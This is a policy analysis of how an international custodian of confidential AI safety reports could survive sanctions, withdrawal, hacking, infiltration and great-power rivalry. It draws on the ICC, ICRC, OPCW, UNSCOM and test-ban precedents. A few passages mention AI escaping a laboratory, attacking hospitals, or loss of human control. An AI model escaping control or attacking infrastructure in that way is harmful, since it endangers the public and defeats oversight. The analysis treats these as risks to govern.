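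The measures take full effect on 7 April 2027. The International Criminal Court's 125 member states met from 30 November to discuss how to delay or soften them, but diplomats expected no agreement on reforms that might satisfy Washington (van den Berg, 2026, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*). On 3 December the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, was still urging members to prepare ways to keep the court running (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Netherlands urges ICC member states to unite against US sanctions*). Three judges are suing the US government to overturn the sanctions on them (MLex, *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*).

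The European Union could use its blocking statute, a 1996 law that forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. Berendsen has called it the "nuclear option". In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urges the European Commission to activate it before the six months run out. But TRT World Research Centre's *A Shield with Gaps* argues that the EU cannot make companies put European law before their access to American markets. Experience supports this. In 2018 the EU extended the statute to renewed American sanctions on Iran, but large European companies, including the French oil company Total, still left the country.

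Some suppliers did not wait for the court to be listed. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had declined new contracts with the court by September. The report relies on the Russian state news agency TASS, so it warrants some caution.

The loss of informants is better documented and would matter more for an AI custodian. Investico's *Organisaties die opkomen voor mensenrechten stoppen met leveren bewijsmateriaal* and the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung surveyed 100 non-profit organisations and found that at least 20 had stopped or sharply reduced their cooperation with the court since 2025. Comiteau (2026), in *Human rights orgs cut ties with ICC under US sanctions pressure*, notes that some of them were not under sanctions themselves. A German group said it could not risk all its other work. The Netherlands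 has to protect the court as its host, but the Dutch foreign ministry said it had no special responsibility to shield such groups.

If the United States sanctioned an AI custodian, an American developer that deposited an incident report with it could be committing a crime, and so could an American analyst who kept working there. An employee who wanted to report a danger would first have to ask a lawyer whether calling the custodian counted as providing it with a service. She might have a free-speech defence, though few employees would want to rely on it. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from punishing two American human-rights advocates for helping the ICC's prosecutor, because the sanctions order probably violated their freedom of speech.

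Sanctions could stop new information from reaching the archive, though they would not give anyone access to what it already holds. The ICC's preparations would be worth copying: software and banking from outside the United States, tested backups, and salary funds held in several currencies. None of these measures would replace American depositors. The ICC can still investigate crimes in countries far from the United States, but a custodian of AI safety information would lose many of its most important sources.

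The United States has less reason to attack a custodian than a court that tries to imprison its allies. But a scholar interviewed in *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026) suggests that Washington may see the ICC as an "institutional pilot". A custodian that publicly warned about an American model shortly before a company's share sale could make powerful enemies.

### Losing members and money

A government can also weaken an international body by leaving it. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them connected with the UN. The list included the UN's climate convention and some bodies whose work is closer to a custodian's, such as the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cyber defences. The IAEA was not on the list. For UN bodies without formal membership, the United States would stop taking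 part and paying as far as American law allowed.

The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice. It had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, about $260 million. It had been the WHO's largest donor, and the organisation planned to cut its staff by nearly a quarter. The WHO's immunity gave it no way to collect the money.

A small archive could protect itself against a loss of funds more easily than the WHO could. It could build a reserve worth several years' costs and cap any one government's contribution at, say, a tenth of its budget. It could also charge developers fees, but if it depended on them, it would find it awkward to criticise those developers.

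The legal consequences of withdrawal would be harder to manage. If a developer deposited a report under a promise of immunity in 2028 and the United States withdrew in 2030, an American court might then be able to demand the report.

The custodian's treaty could keep earlier deposits protected after a member leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty similarly protects foreign investors' existing energy investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. Italy left in 2016 and still faced new claims from investors. Congress could override such a clause in American courts, but a president acting alone could not.

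### Hacking

On 19 January 2022 the ICRC disclosed that hackers had accessed personal data on more than 515,000 people, including prisoners, missing people and families separated by war or migration. At least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had collected the data for a programme that helps relatives find each other. The data was stored on servers in Switzerland that an outside company ran for the ICRC.

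According to the ICRC, the attackers got in on 9 November 2021 through a flaw in a password-management program. A patch had been available since September, but the ICRC had not installed it in time. The attackers then posed as legitimate users and administrators. Some of their code would run only on the ICRC's servers, which suggests that they had targeted it deliberately. The ICRC discovered them after 70 days, while installing better detection software.

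The ICRC took the servers offline, and staff searched for missing people with spreadsheets and other simple tools until it could restore the system. It has not publicly said who was responsible. It received no ransom demand, and by February 2022 it had found no conclusive evidence that anyone had published or sold the data. It added a second login check and stronger monitoring before reopening the system.

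The inviolability of the ICRC's archives was no use against an unidentified attacker. Even if the ICRC had identified the attacker as a foreign intelligence service, it could probably have done little except protest.

In April 2018 the Netherlands caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, trying to hack the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. The officers had flown to Amsterdam on 10 April with diplomatic passports. On 13 April they parked a hired car at a hotel beside the OPCW's headquarters, with an antenna hidden under a coat in the boot and pointed at the building. They could use the antenna to try to intercept staff Wi-Fi logins, and then use the logins to enter the network.

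The OPCW was then examining the nerve agent that had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Dutch military intelligence, working with the British, stopped the four men and put them on a plane to Moscow the same day. They had planned to travel on to Switzerland and had been researching a laboratory in Spiez that analyses samples for the OPCW. Russia said the visit was routine.

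The host country's intelligence service protected the OPCW. A small custodian could not follow suspected GRU officers from an airport, so it too would need a host willing and able to do this. But a service that watches the custodian's building for spies can also see which engineers visit, and the Swiss service's long silence about Crypto AG gives depositors reason to worry. Meetings with employees might have to happen elsewhere.

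Hacking is also becoming easier, now that models such as OpenAI's Astra can find unknown software flaws. The intruders who breached the ICRC used a flaw that the software's maker had already fixed, but a custodian with an internet-connected archive would have to expect attacks through flaws that nobody had reported.

### Infiltration

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It had few experts or instruments of its own, so governments lent it inspectors, often paid their salaries, and supplied equipment and intelligence. From 1996, inspectors carried radio scanners to learn how Iraqi guards moved hidden weapons material. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the scanners, and the United States, Britain and Israel helped interpret the recordings.

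American intelligence also ran an operation that UNSCOM did not know about. The Washington Post reported in March 1999, citing US officials and documents, that American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. For nearly three years, the equipment intercepted Iraqi military communications unrelated to the inspectors' search.

UNSCOM had already withdrawn its inspectors from Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, and Iraq never let them back. The spying was only one reason, since Iraq had obstructed inspections for years. But it supported an Iraqi complaint that Western governments had dismissed. This precedent made Iran's unproven accusations against the IAEA in 2025 easier to believe.

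The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999. The UN employed the new inspectors and paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to trade the inspectors' findings for it. Iraq admitted the inspectors in November 2002, mainly because it faced the threat of invasion. The reform removed an easy route for spies, but it may not have kept all of them out.

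An AI custodian would do better to employ its own analysts on long contracts, even if this meant having fewer of them, than to repeat UNSCOM's mistake of borrowing staff. Many people who can judge a report on a dangerous model work for developers or government AI institutes, and borrowing them would be quicker and cheaper than hiring. But an analyst on loan from a national institute expects to return to it, and her promotion may depend on people who would like to know what she has read.

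The custodian would also depend on tools made by outsiders. Analysts with thousands of pages of logs would probably want an AI model to search them. If they used a commercial model over the internet, the company that ran it could receive the contents of a rival's deposit, and a US court could demand whatever the company kept. The custodian could download a model and run it on machines with no outside connection, but its staff would still have to check that nobody had tampered with the software.

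Hiring people directly does not remove the danger. In April 2022 a man who called himself Viktor Muller Ferreira, a Brazilian with a master's degree from an American university, flew to the Netherlands for an internship at the ICC. Dutch intelligence identified him as Sergey Cherkasov, a GRU officer who had spent years building the false identity, and the Netherlands sent him back to Brazil. As an intern, he might have had access to the court's building and some of its computer systems. The court's own recruiters probably could not have discovered who he was.

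A custodian could ask governments to check applicants, but each government could then keep out people it disliked, as Iran did with the IAEA's inspectors. It seems more practical to assume that some employee will eventually be a spy and to limit what any one person can take. The custodian might require two people to be present to open a file, and let analysts see only the cases they work on. Splitting the keys between countries would limit access further.

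### The danger of a single archive

An archive of every developer's weaknesses would be more useful to a spy than any one developer's files. It would show which flaws several models shared, which company was slowest to repair them, and what no company had noticed. The custodian's comparison of developers is one of the best reasons to create the archive, but it would also be the most valuable document for a spy to steal.

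Invented numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose four developers each have an independent one in ten chance per year of losing their files to a spy. The chance of the spy getting all four companies' files in the same year would be one in 10,000. If all four deposited copies in an archive five times as well protected, that chance would rise to at least one in 50, or 200 times as high.

Real thefts are not independent, because a government that has found a way into one developer can try it on the others. The true difference would therefore be smaller. But the archive would not make the developers any safer, because they would keep their originals. The chance that at least one of them had its files stolen in a given year would still be about 34 per cent.

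Intelligence agencies have kept collections of this kind, and two lost control of theirs. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, stole a large part of the agency's hacking tools from a specialised unit's closed network. The CIA did not notice until WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017. An internal review found that staff had shared administrators' passwords, controls on removable drives did not work, and users could read old files indefinitely.

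A month later a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools from the US National Security Agency. How the group got them is still not publicly known. In May someone used one of the tools to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. The tool exploited a flaw in Windows for which Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. Information about a weakness can therefore stay dangerous after the developer has fixed it. This would be especially true of AI models that people have downloaded, because the developer cannot fix their copies.

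One reply to the hacking concern is that a custodian can guard a small archive much better than a developer can guard its offices. A developer has thousands of employees who need its systems every day, while a custodian might have 20 analysts and could keep its files in a locked room, on machines that have never been online. The GRU's antenna could not have reached a computer without Wi-Fi. In 2012 hackers took the contact details of experts who worked with the IAEA from an old server and published them, but the agency said that its confidential safeguards data was not affected.

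Keeping an archive offline makes remote theft much harder but gives less protection against people who can enter the building. Schulte took files from a closed network. Iran kept its nuclear weapons archive on paper and discs in safes in an ordinary-looking warehouse in Tehran. In January 2018, Israeli agents broke in at night, cut open some of the safes and carried away about 50,000 pages and 163 discs. They knew which safes to open, which suggests they had help or had watched the place for a long time.

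These cases cannot show how often such archives fail, because the public hears about spectacular thefts but not about archives that stayed secure or thefts that nobody noticed. Most also involve organisations with far more enemies and staff than a custodian would have. Still, the CIA lost its collection to one employee, despite knowing more about security than any new body in Geneva would.

Even without a custodian, companies' secrets do not all stay separate. METR already holds a comparison of four developers, and it keeps its files with commercial cloud companies. Moving such a comparison to an offline archive would probably make it safer, provided METR did not keep its own copy. Collecting raw incident logs that had never left the developers would make them less safe.

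An offline archive is also slow to use in an emergency. If a model starts attacking hospitals outside working hours, somebody has to go to the locked room and find the relevant file before the custodian can send a warning. The custodian could prepare short alerts in advance and keep them on a separate system for its duty staff. Hackers could reach that information more easily, but an alert can list the connections hospitals should block without explaining how to repeat the attack.

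A custodian can most reliably reduce the damage from a theft by keeping less. The CIA's unit let old material pile up, and the ICRC's attackers could reach half a million people's records in one place. A custodian could delete technical details once they were no longer dangerous or useful, and keep only a summary for comparisons. It should also refuse descriptions of unrepaired flaws that only the developer can fix and nobody else can yet guard against, because storing a second copy in Geneva would add risk.

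## How the United States, China and Russia respond to outside bodies

The home states of the leading developers can forbid deposits, which could leave even a well-guarded archive with little worth storing. In September 2026 the United States, China and Russia each told the UN Security Council what kind of international control over AI they would accept. Only China spoke in favour of global governance. Two days later the United States and China announced a bilateral arrangement.

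### Three positions at the Security Council

France, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, called a meeting on 23 September about the most advanced AI models. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

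According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, asked for secure cross-border channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, asked for a system to notify other countries of incidents that affect global security. A custodian or a group of governments could run either system.

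Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he also rejected any new global structure to constrain the technology. He had taken the same position at the Council a year earlier, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, and again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*). President Trump repeated it in Shenzhen in November.

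The United States objects mainly to bodies that make rules, so its objection may not cover one that only stores reports. But such a body would need the United States to promise it immunity from American courts and agencies, even for an archive about American companies. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment describes an administration that prefers one-to-one bargaining and wants international bureaucracies to have less discretion. Such an administration might dislike promising immunity at least as much as accepting an outside body's rules.

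China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for international cooperation that gives development and security equal weight. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes this as a call for shared global governance. Xi Jinping had made a similar case in Shanghai in July, asking for shared rules and technical standards.

China gives up little by supporting governance in general. In its speech to the Council, it did not say whether a developer in Hangzhou could send an outside body a candid report on a dangerous model, which is the question that matters most to a custodian. Chinese officials already have several legal powers to stop such a report, and a general call for cooperation does not limit those powers.

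Russia's deputy ambassador said that people must keep control of AI, but that each state should choose its own controls. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he also wanted international dialogue to be inclusive, based on consensus and conducted between governments. Requiring consensus would let Russia block any custodian rule it disliked. Keeping the process between governments would leave little room for a body that takes information directly from companies and their employees. Russia might accept a custodian modelled on the IAEA, which gets companies' information through their governments.

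All three countries are permanent members of the Security Council, so any of them could veto a resolution there to create a custodian. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, which could set up a custodian as part of the UN. The 1946 Convention on the UN's immunities would then protect the archive in the United States. This is probably the quickest way to get immunity that American courts would recognise without asking the US government for a new treaty. But the US government would not have to allow deposits, and it could use export controls to stop them if it resented having the archive imposed on it.

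### The call from 21 countries

The day before the Council met, the Dutch government published a statement by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the leaders of Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore among the signatories. The signatories wanted companies to test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. They also wanted governments to agree common standards and share reports of serious incidents.

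The signatories also asked UN members to consider a new international body. It would set standards, verify that countries and companies were following them, and call states together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. The body would need confidential information for this work, so it could also serve as a custodian of safety information. But the two roles would sometimes conflict, because the body could use an incident report that a developer had volunteered as evidence that the developer had broken the standards.

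The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Britain and France probably did not mean this as a rejection. The French foreign minister urged the Council to build a global system of AI governance under the UN, and Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The American and Chinese absences are more serious because most of the developers with the most dangerous information are in those two countries.

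The 21 countries could still start without them. These governments have some leverage because foreign developers want to sell to their citizens. EU law, for example, already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. A custodian could also take disclosures from employees who had moved abroad. But it would have little information about models that companies use only internally.

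### A channel with no third party

Xi was in Washington on a state visit while these discussions took place in New York. When the visit ended on 25 September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The Chinese version uses "AI" in both places, as the two texts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show.

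Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcement did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which let leaders talk during a crisis but did not store anything or let either side check what the other had said.

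The governments said the next round of the dialogue would take place in November, but there is no public confirmation that it did. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said around 10 November that the United States had begun work on a new round, and the Russian state agency Sputnik reported this as the start of the talks. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming and said that neither government had announced a date. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin also said they were due that month.

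Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Officials had discussed making AI cooperation one of the meeting's results, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. The two countries have been more open about trade. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that their new Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November and that China announced this six days later. The lack of a similar announcement about AI suggests that the November round was delayed, though the governments may have met without announcing it.

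Nobody has said publicly who runs the incident channel either. Bessent has led the work on the American side, and he and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the two countries' trade consultations. China's commerce ministry says the first AI dialogue took place within those consultations in September (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). In October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the next meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry referred the question to the responsible department without naming it, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments were still developing the channel on 12 November.

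Running the AI dialogue through finance and trade officials makes it vulnerable to trade disputes. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI talks could too. China has suspended or refused talks during disputes with the United States before. It suspended several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

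*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives the fullest public list of what the channel still lacks. The governments have to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents each must report and how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one fails to report. The article adds that without reports there will be no record of cases to show how the risks are changing.

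A custodian could keep that record. If the two governments also sent each alert to Geneva, they could settle later disputes about who had warned whom, and when, using a record that neither could alter. They have shown no interest in this so far, and may prefer a channel that leaves no outside record because it lets a government admit an embarrassing failure only to its rival.

### What monitoring reveals to a rival

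An alert channel relies on each government to report its own failures. Governments that agreed to limit something dangerous, such as AI systems doing research without supervision, would want a way to check that the others were complying. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why rivals so often fail to agree on one.

Arms races are expensive, so both rivals could gain by agreeing to build fewer weapons. Each also has a reason to cheat, so the agreement needs monitoring. But monitoring that can reveal cheating may also show a rival where the weapons are, how they work and how to defeat them. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring would reveal cheating without endangering a side that complies. Coe and Vaynman argue that often no such level exists. They find evidence in the great powers' arms competition between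 the world wars, the Cold War, and the inspections of Iraq after 1991, where American intelligence used the inspectors' equipment to spy.

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreeing on inspections for a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered up to three inspections a year of suspicious underground tremors, and the United States wanted at least seven. Soviet leaders said that inspectors would spy, while American officials feared that three visits would miss secret tests. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

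AI is probably harder to monitor than nuclear tests. To check that a developer supervises its research agents, an inspector might have to read the agents' logs, and would learn from them how the company trains its models. Counting serious incidents would reveal much less, but a developer could cheat by recording a serious incident as a minor one. Military and civilian work also use many of the same models, so an inspector looking for dangers in a commercial product could learn about a weapon.

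A custodian could improve this trade-off by seeing the details and telling the rival only the result. The United States, Russia and the IAEA tried something similar between 1996 and 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to let the IAEA verify plutonium from dismantled warheads without learning the warheads' design. Their engineers built prototypes that measured a sealed container and showed only a green or red light, depending on whether the contents met agreed criteria. The prototypes worked in demonstrations, but the project ended without an agreement to use them.

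One difficulty was that each side had to trust the machine. The country that owned the warheads feared a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors feared that the machine would always show green. A custodian's analysts would face the same suspicions. They would also lack a simple test because, as Cotra describes, the science is unsettled, and a passing result has little value if experts disagree about what should count as a pass.

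### When joining is worth the risk

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows which states would be likely to refuse. Suppose a state joins a custodian only if its gain, *G*, is larger than the probability of a leak, *p*, times the harm a leak would do, *H*:

*G* > *p* × *H*, or equivalently *p* < *G* / *H*

The gain includes warnings about other countries' models and some assurance about what rivals are doing. The harm is what the state would lose if its deposits reached a rival. All three values cover the same period, say five years.

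If the gain *G* is 10 and the harm *H* from a leak is 100, the state joins when it thinks the chance of a leak is below 10 per cent. A country with more advanced AI has more secrets to lose, so its harm might be 200. With the same gain, it joins only when it thinks the chance is below 5 per cent. An archive with a one in 50 chance of a leak each year has about a 9.6 per cent chance of a leak over five years. The first state would narrowly accept that risk, but the more advanced one would refuse.

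The leader's refusal makes the custodian less useful to everyone else. If the follower's gain falls from 10 to 3 because the archive no longer has information about the most capable models, the follower's limit falls to 3 per cent and it leaves too.

| State (invented values) | Gain *G* | Harm *H* | Joins if leak probability is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, if the leader joins | 10 | 100 | 10% |
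| Leader | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| Follower, if the leader refuses | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| Leader, if it deposits only summaries | 6 | 40 | 15% |

The last row shows a possible solution, which is to deposit summaries instead of full logs. This reduces the gain, because other states can check less, but it may reduce the harm much more. In this example, the leader would then accept the archive it had refused.

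The calculation leaves out the risk that already exists without a custodian. If a rival has an even chance of stealing the same file from the developer anyway, a leak from the custodian adds about half as much expected harm, and the leader's limit for full logs rises from 5 to 10 per cent. The relevant risk for Washington is therefore the espionage risk that a custodian adds, which depends partly on how well American companies protect their own files.

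Governments may also disagree about *G*. A rival's safety reports are worth little to an administration that sees AI mainly as a race, but much more to one that thinks an accident in a Chinese laboratory could reach American hospitals. With a gain of 30 and a harm of 200, even the leader would accept a leak probability of almost 15 per cent. A serious international incident or the discovery of a spy at the custodian could quickly change a government's estimates.

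Russia's developers are behind those of the United States and China, so Russia would lose less from a leak of its own deposits and could learn a lot from everyone else's. If every member could read the whole archive, the countries with the fewest secrets would benefit most. The custodian could let each state read only as much detail as it supplies, but this would give some members more access than others, and Russia's demand for an inclusive dialogue suggests that it would object.

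### A rival's instrument, or the only holder both would tolerate

A government could see a custodian as a rival's instrument even if it never leaked. Most people with the skills to staff it have worked for American or Chinese institutions, and its funders would probably be wealthy countries, most of them American allies. Most of the 21 signatories that Stanciuc names are also American allies, so Chinese officials might see a body founded by this group as Western, whatever its rules.

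Chinese officials have already complained about groups of this kind. When asked on 16 November about a new agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive groups, according to China News Service. American politicians could make the opposite complaint about a body within the UN, where China has many supporters and the United States often loses votes.

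An American government may also distrust a custodian simply because it is independent. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic offers some indirect evidence for this. The company wanted assurances that the government would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a California court had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

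The case's relevance to a custodian is only an inference, because it did not concern stored information or foreign bodies. But a government that sees a threat in an American company's control over its own product may be even less willing to let foreigners keep descriptions of that product's weaknesses, especially if the government's armed forces use it. A custodian's best answer would be that it could not change or switch off any model, but its knowledge of the model could still help an enemy.

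The argument for a neutral holder is that rivals sometimes accept one because the alternative is to trust each other. In January 1981, the United States and Iran agreed on the release of 52 American hostages in Tehran. Iran would not free them before the United States returned frozen Iranian money, and the United States would not return it first. So almost $8 billion went into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. When Algeria confirmed that the hostages had left Iran, the Bank of England released the money. The two governments were enemies with no diplomatic relations, and Algeria was not a close ally of either.

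The comparison has limits. The money could be in only one place, so each side could see whether the other had been paid, whereas Algeria could have secretly copied a file before returning it. The arrangement also lasted days, and a custodian would have to remain trustworthy for decades. It still suggests that each rival has to think the holder is less likely to cheat it than the other rival is, but neither has to like the holder.

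The United States and China have so far chosen direct contact on AI. This may be enough for urgent warnings, which a third party would only slow down. A third party would be more useful when one government does not believe the other. Suppose China says that an AI system that attacked American hospitals had escaped from a laboratory by accident. The United States might suspect a deliberate attack, and China would not want to give American intelligence agencies the laboratory's logs to disprove this. A small team from countries that both accept could read the logs in China and report whether they support the explanation. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that a government could mistake a technical event for an attack because the two countries have no shared understanding of how to respond.

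The team would need to exist before the incident, because governments in a crisis are unlikely to agree quickly on whom to trust. Each government could approve a list of experts in advance, as states do with IAEA inspectors. Both governments seem more likely to agree to this than to the much larger request of depositing their companies' secrets in Geneva.

### The nuclear test-ban data centre in Vienna

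The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not taken effect because it lacks nine of the 44 national ratifications it requires. The United States and China signed it but did not ratify it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023. All three still take part in the treaty's monitoring system.

The planned network has 321 stations around the world, most of which already operate. They detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and radioactive particles in the air. The stations send their measurements to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which belongs to the organisation preparing for the treaty. Computers there compile a first list of events within hours, and analysts then check it. Every country that has signed the treaty can receive the raw measurements and the centre's analysis.

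Equal access makes the centre easier to trust. A government that suspects the analysts of bias can have its own scientists analyse the measurements and compare the results. The centre's staff cannot favour one member by giving it better data, because every member is entitled to all of it. The stations also sign their data digitally, so a recipient can detect tampering. The centre describes each event but leaves governments to judge whether it was a nuclear explosion, so no state has to accept an international official's verdict about itself or an ally.

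The system has worked well where the evidence was clear. It detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Members received the first automatic analysis of the February 2013 test in a little over an hour, before North Korea had announced the test.

It has also shown the limits of voluntary cooperation. On 8 August 2019, an explosion during a Russian weapons test near the village of Nyonoksa killed several people and released radiation. Two days later, two Russian stations that measure radioactive particles stopped sending data, and two more soon followed. A Russian official said that sending data was voluntary. The centre could not make the stations resume, but every member could see the gap, which probably drew more attention to the accident. An AI custodian could likewise publish which developers or governments had stopped reporting without revealing anything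 they had told it.

In February 2026 a US official accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020. China denied it. The head of the test-ban organisation said its network had not detected anything at that time consistent with a nuclear test explosion. The alleged explosion was very small, and the network may miss explosions of that size, so the shared data did not settle the dispute. But other governments could use the data to examine the American claim without relying on Washington or Beijing.

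Rivals tolerate equal access because seismic measurements contain few secrets. They can show that a bomb exploded and roughly how large it was, but not how to build one. In the calculation above, *H* is therefore small for an honest state. The treaty's intrusive part is on-site inspection, which would need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council. Inspections cannot start until the treaty takes effect, so the great powers' acceptance of the data centre is little evidence of whether they would admit the treaty's inspectors.

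An AI custodian could not give every member equal access to its whole archive, because the incident logs could help a rival build or attack a model. It could offer equal access to a basic record of each incident: the date, the kind of harm, its severity, and whether the developer had contained it and when they reported it. Detailed logs would stay with the developer or under stricter protection. According to EconoTimes, Brookings researcher Kyle Chan made a similar suggestion about the American and Chinese talks, saying cooperation could begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

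Seismic stations detect an explosion whether or not the responsible government wants to report it, but the custodian of such a record would hear about most AI incidents only if the developer, its government, an employee or a victim came forward. Equal access would let all members see the same reports, but could not make those reports complete. The custodian could compare them with evidence from outside the developer, such as logs from companies attacked by an AI system, as Hugging Face was. The United States and China would also find reports from victims easier to accept than inspections of their laboratories, because neither government would have to let inspectors in.

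## Proposed AI bodies and a worked design for a custodian

Researchers have published several designs for international AI bodies since 2023. Most would set safety standards or check that states were complying with an agreement, and none is mainly meant to guard secrets. But all of them would need some confidential information, so their designers had to decide who supplies it and who may read it. The designers paid much less attention to who could force the body to disclose it.

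### Who would deposit and who would read

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions: a commission to establish what experts agree on, an organisation to set safety standards, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint project on safety research. Only the standards organisation might monitor compliance.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an international body that would certify that a country regulates AI properly. They wanted to keep most company files from this body, so companies would normally report only to their national regulator. Trager and colleagues warned that states might use a monitoring body to gain access to developers' technology, and cited histories of the IAEA suggesting that this had happened there.

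*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) also proposes that companies report to their own governments. They would give notice of large training runs, describe their security, declare large data centres and share safety test results. National AI institutes would then pass these results to each other, at least in confidence. An international agency would later monitor compliance remotely, using cryptographic methods that do not reveal what a computer is working on, and might eventually inspect data centres.

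Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, partly because its members would fear Chinese espionage. He recalls that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. Like the IAEA, his agency would not protect a developer from the developer's own government, which would receive everything first.

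Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make a much more drastic proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than people. Governments would declare their AI chips and report medium-sized training runs to a technical body. Its staff could examine training code and data only under supervision, with a log of who had seen what, and inspectors could not take data away.

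The draft requires the technical body to protect commercial and state secrets, but also to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. The US government could therefore be entitled to a Chinese developer's secrets. This may be necessary for an agreement between two governments that do not trust an international official to judge for them, but it would make the body a poor custodian.

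The draft covers employees in more detail than most treaties do. It provides anonymous channels for reporting violations, cancels non-disclosure agreements that would prevent reporting, and obliges member states to offer asylum to people who report. The technical body may reveal their identities only when strictly necessary. However, the same article contains the duty to withhold nothing from the two leading governments, and it does not specify which rule prevails. An American engineer who reports a violation therefore cannot tell whether her name could be passed to her own government.

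Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check whether a state is obeying rules on large-scale AI:

- security features built into AI chips,
- devices that sample the data passing between chips,
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use,
- programmes for whistleblowers,
- interviews with staff, and
- national intelligence.

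Data owners could keep their own logs and produce them when asked, so no central archive is needed. Developers could delete sensitive data after a few days or store it encrypted in the owner's country. Storing data this way leaves little for a foreign thief to find in one place, but local courts can still demand the data.

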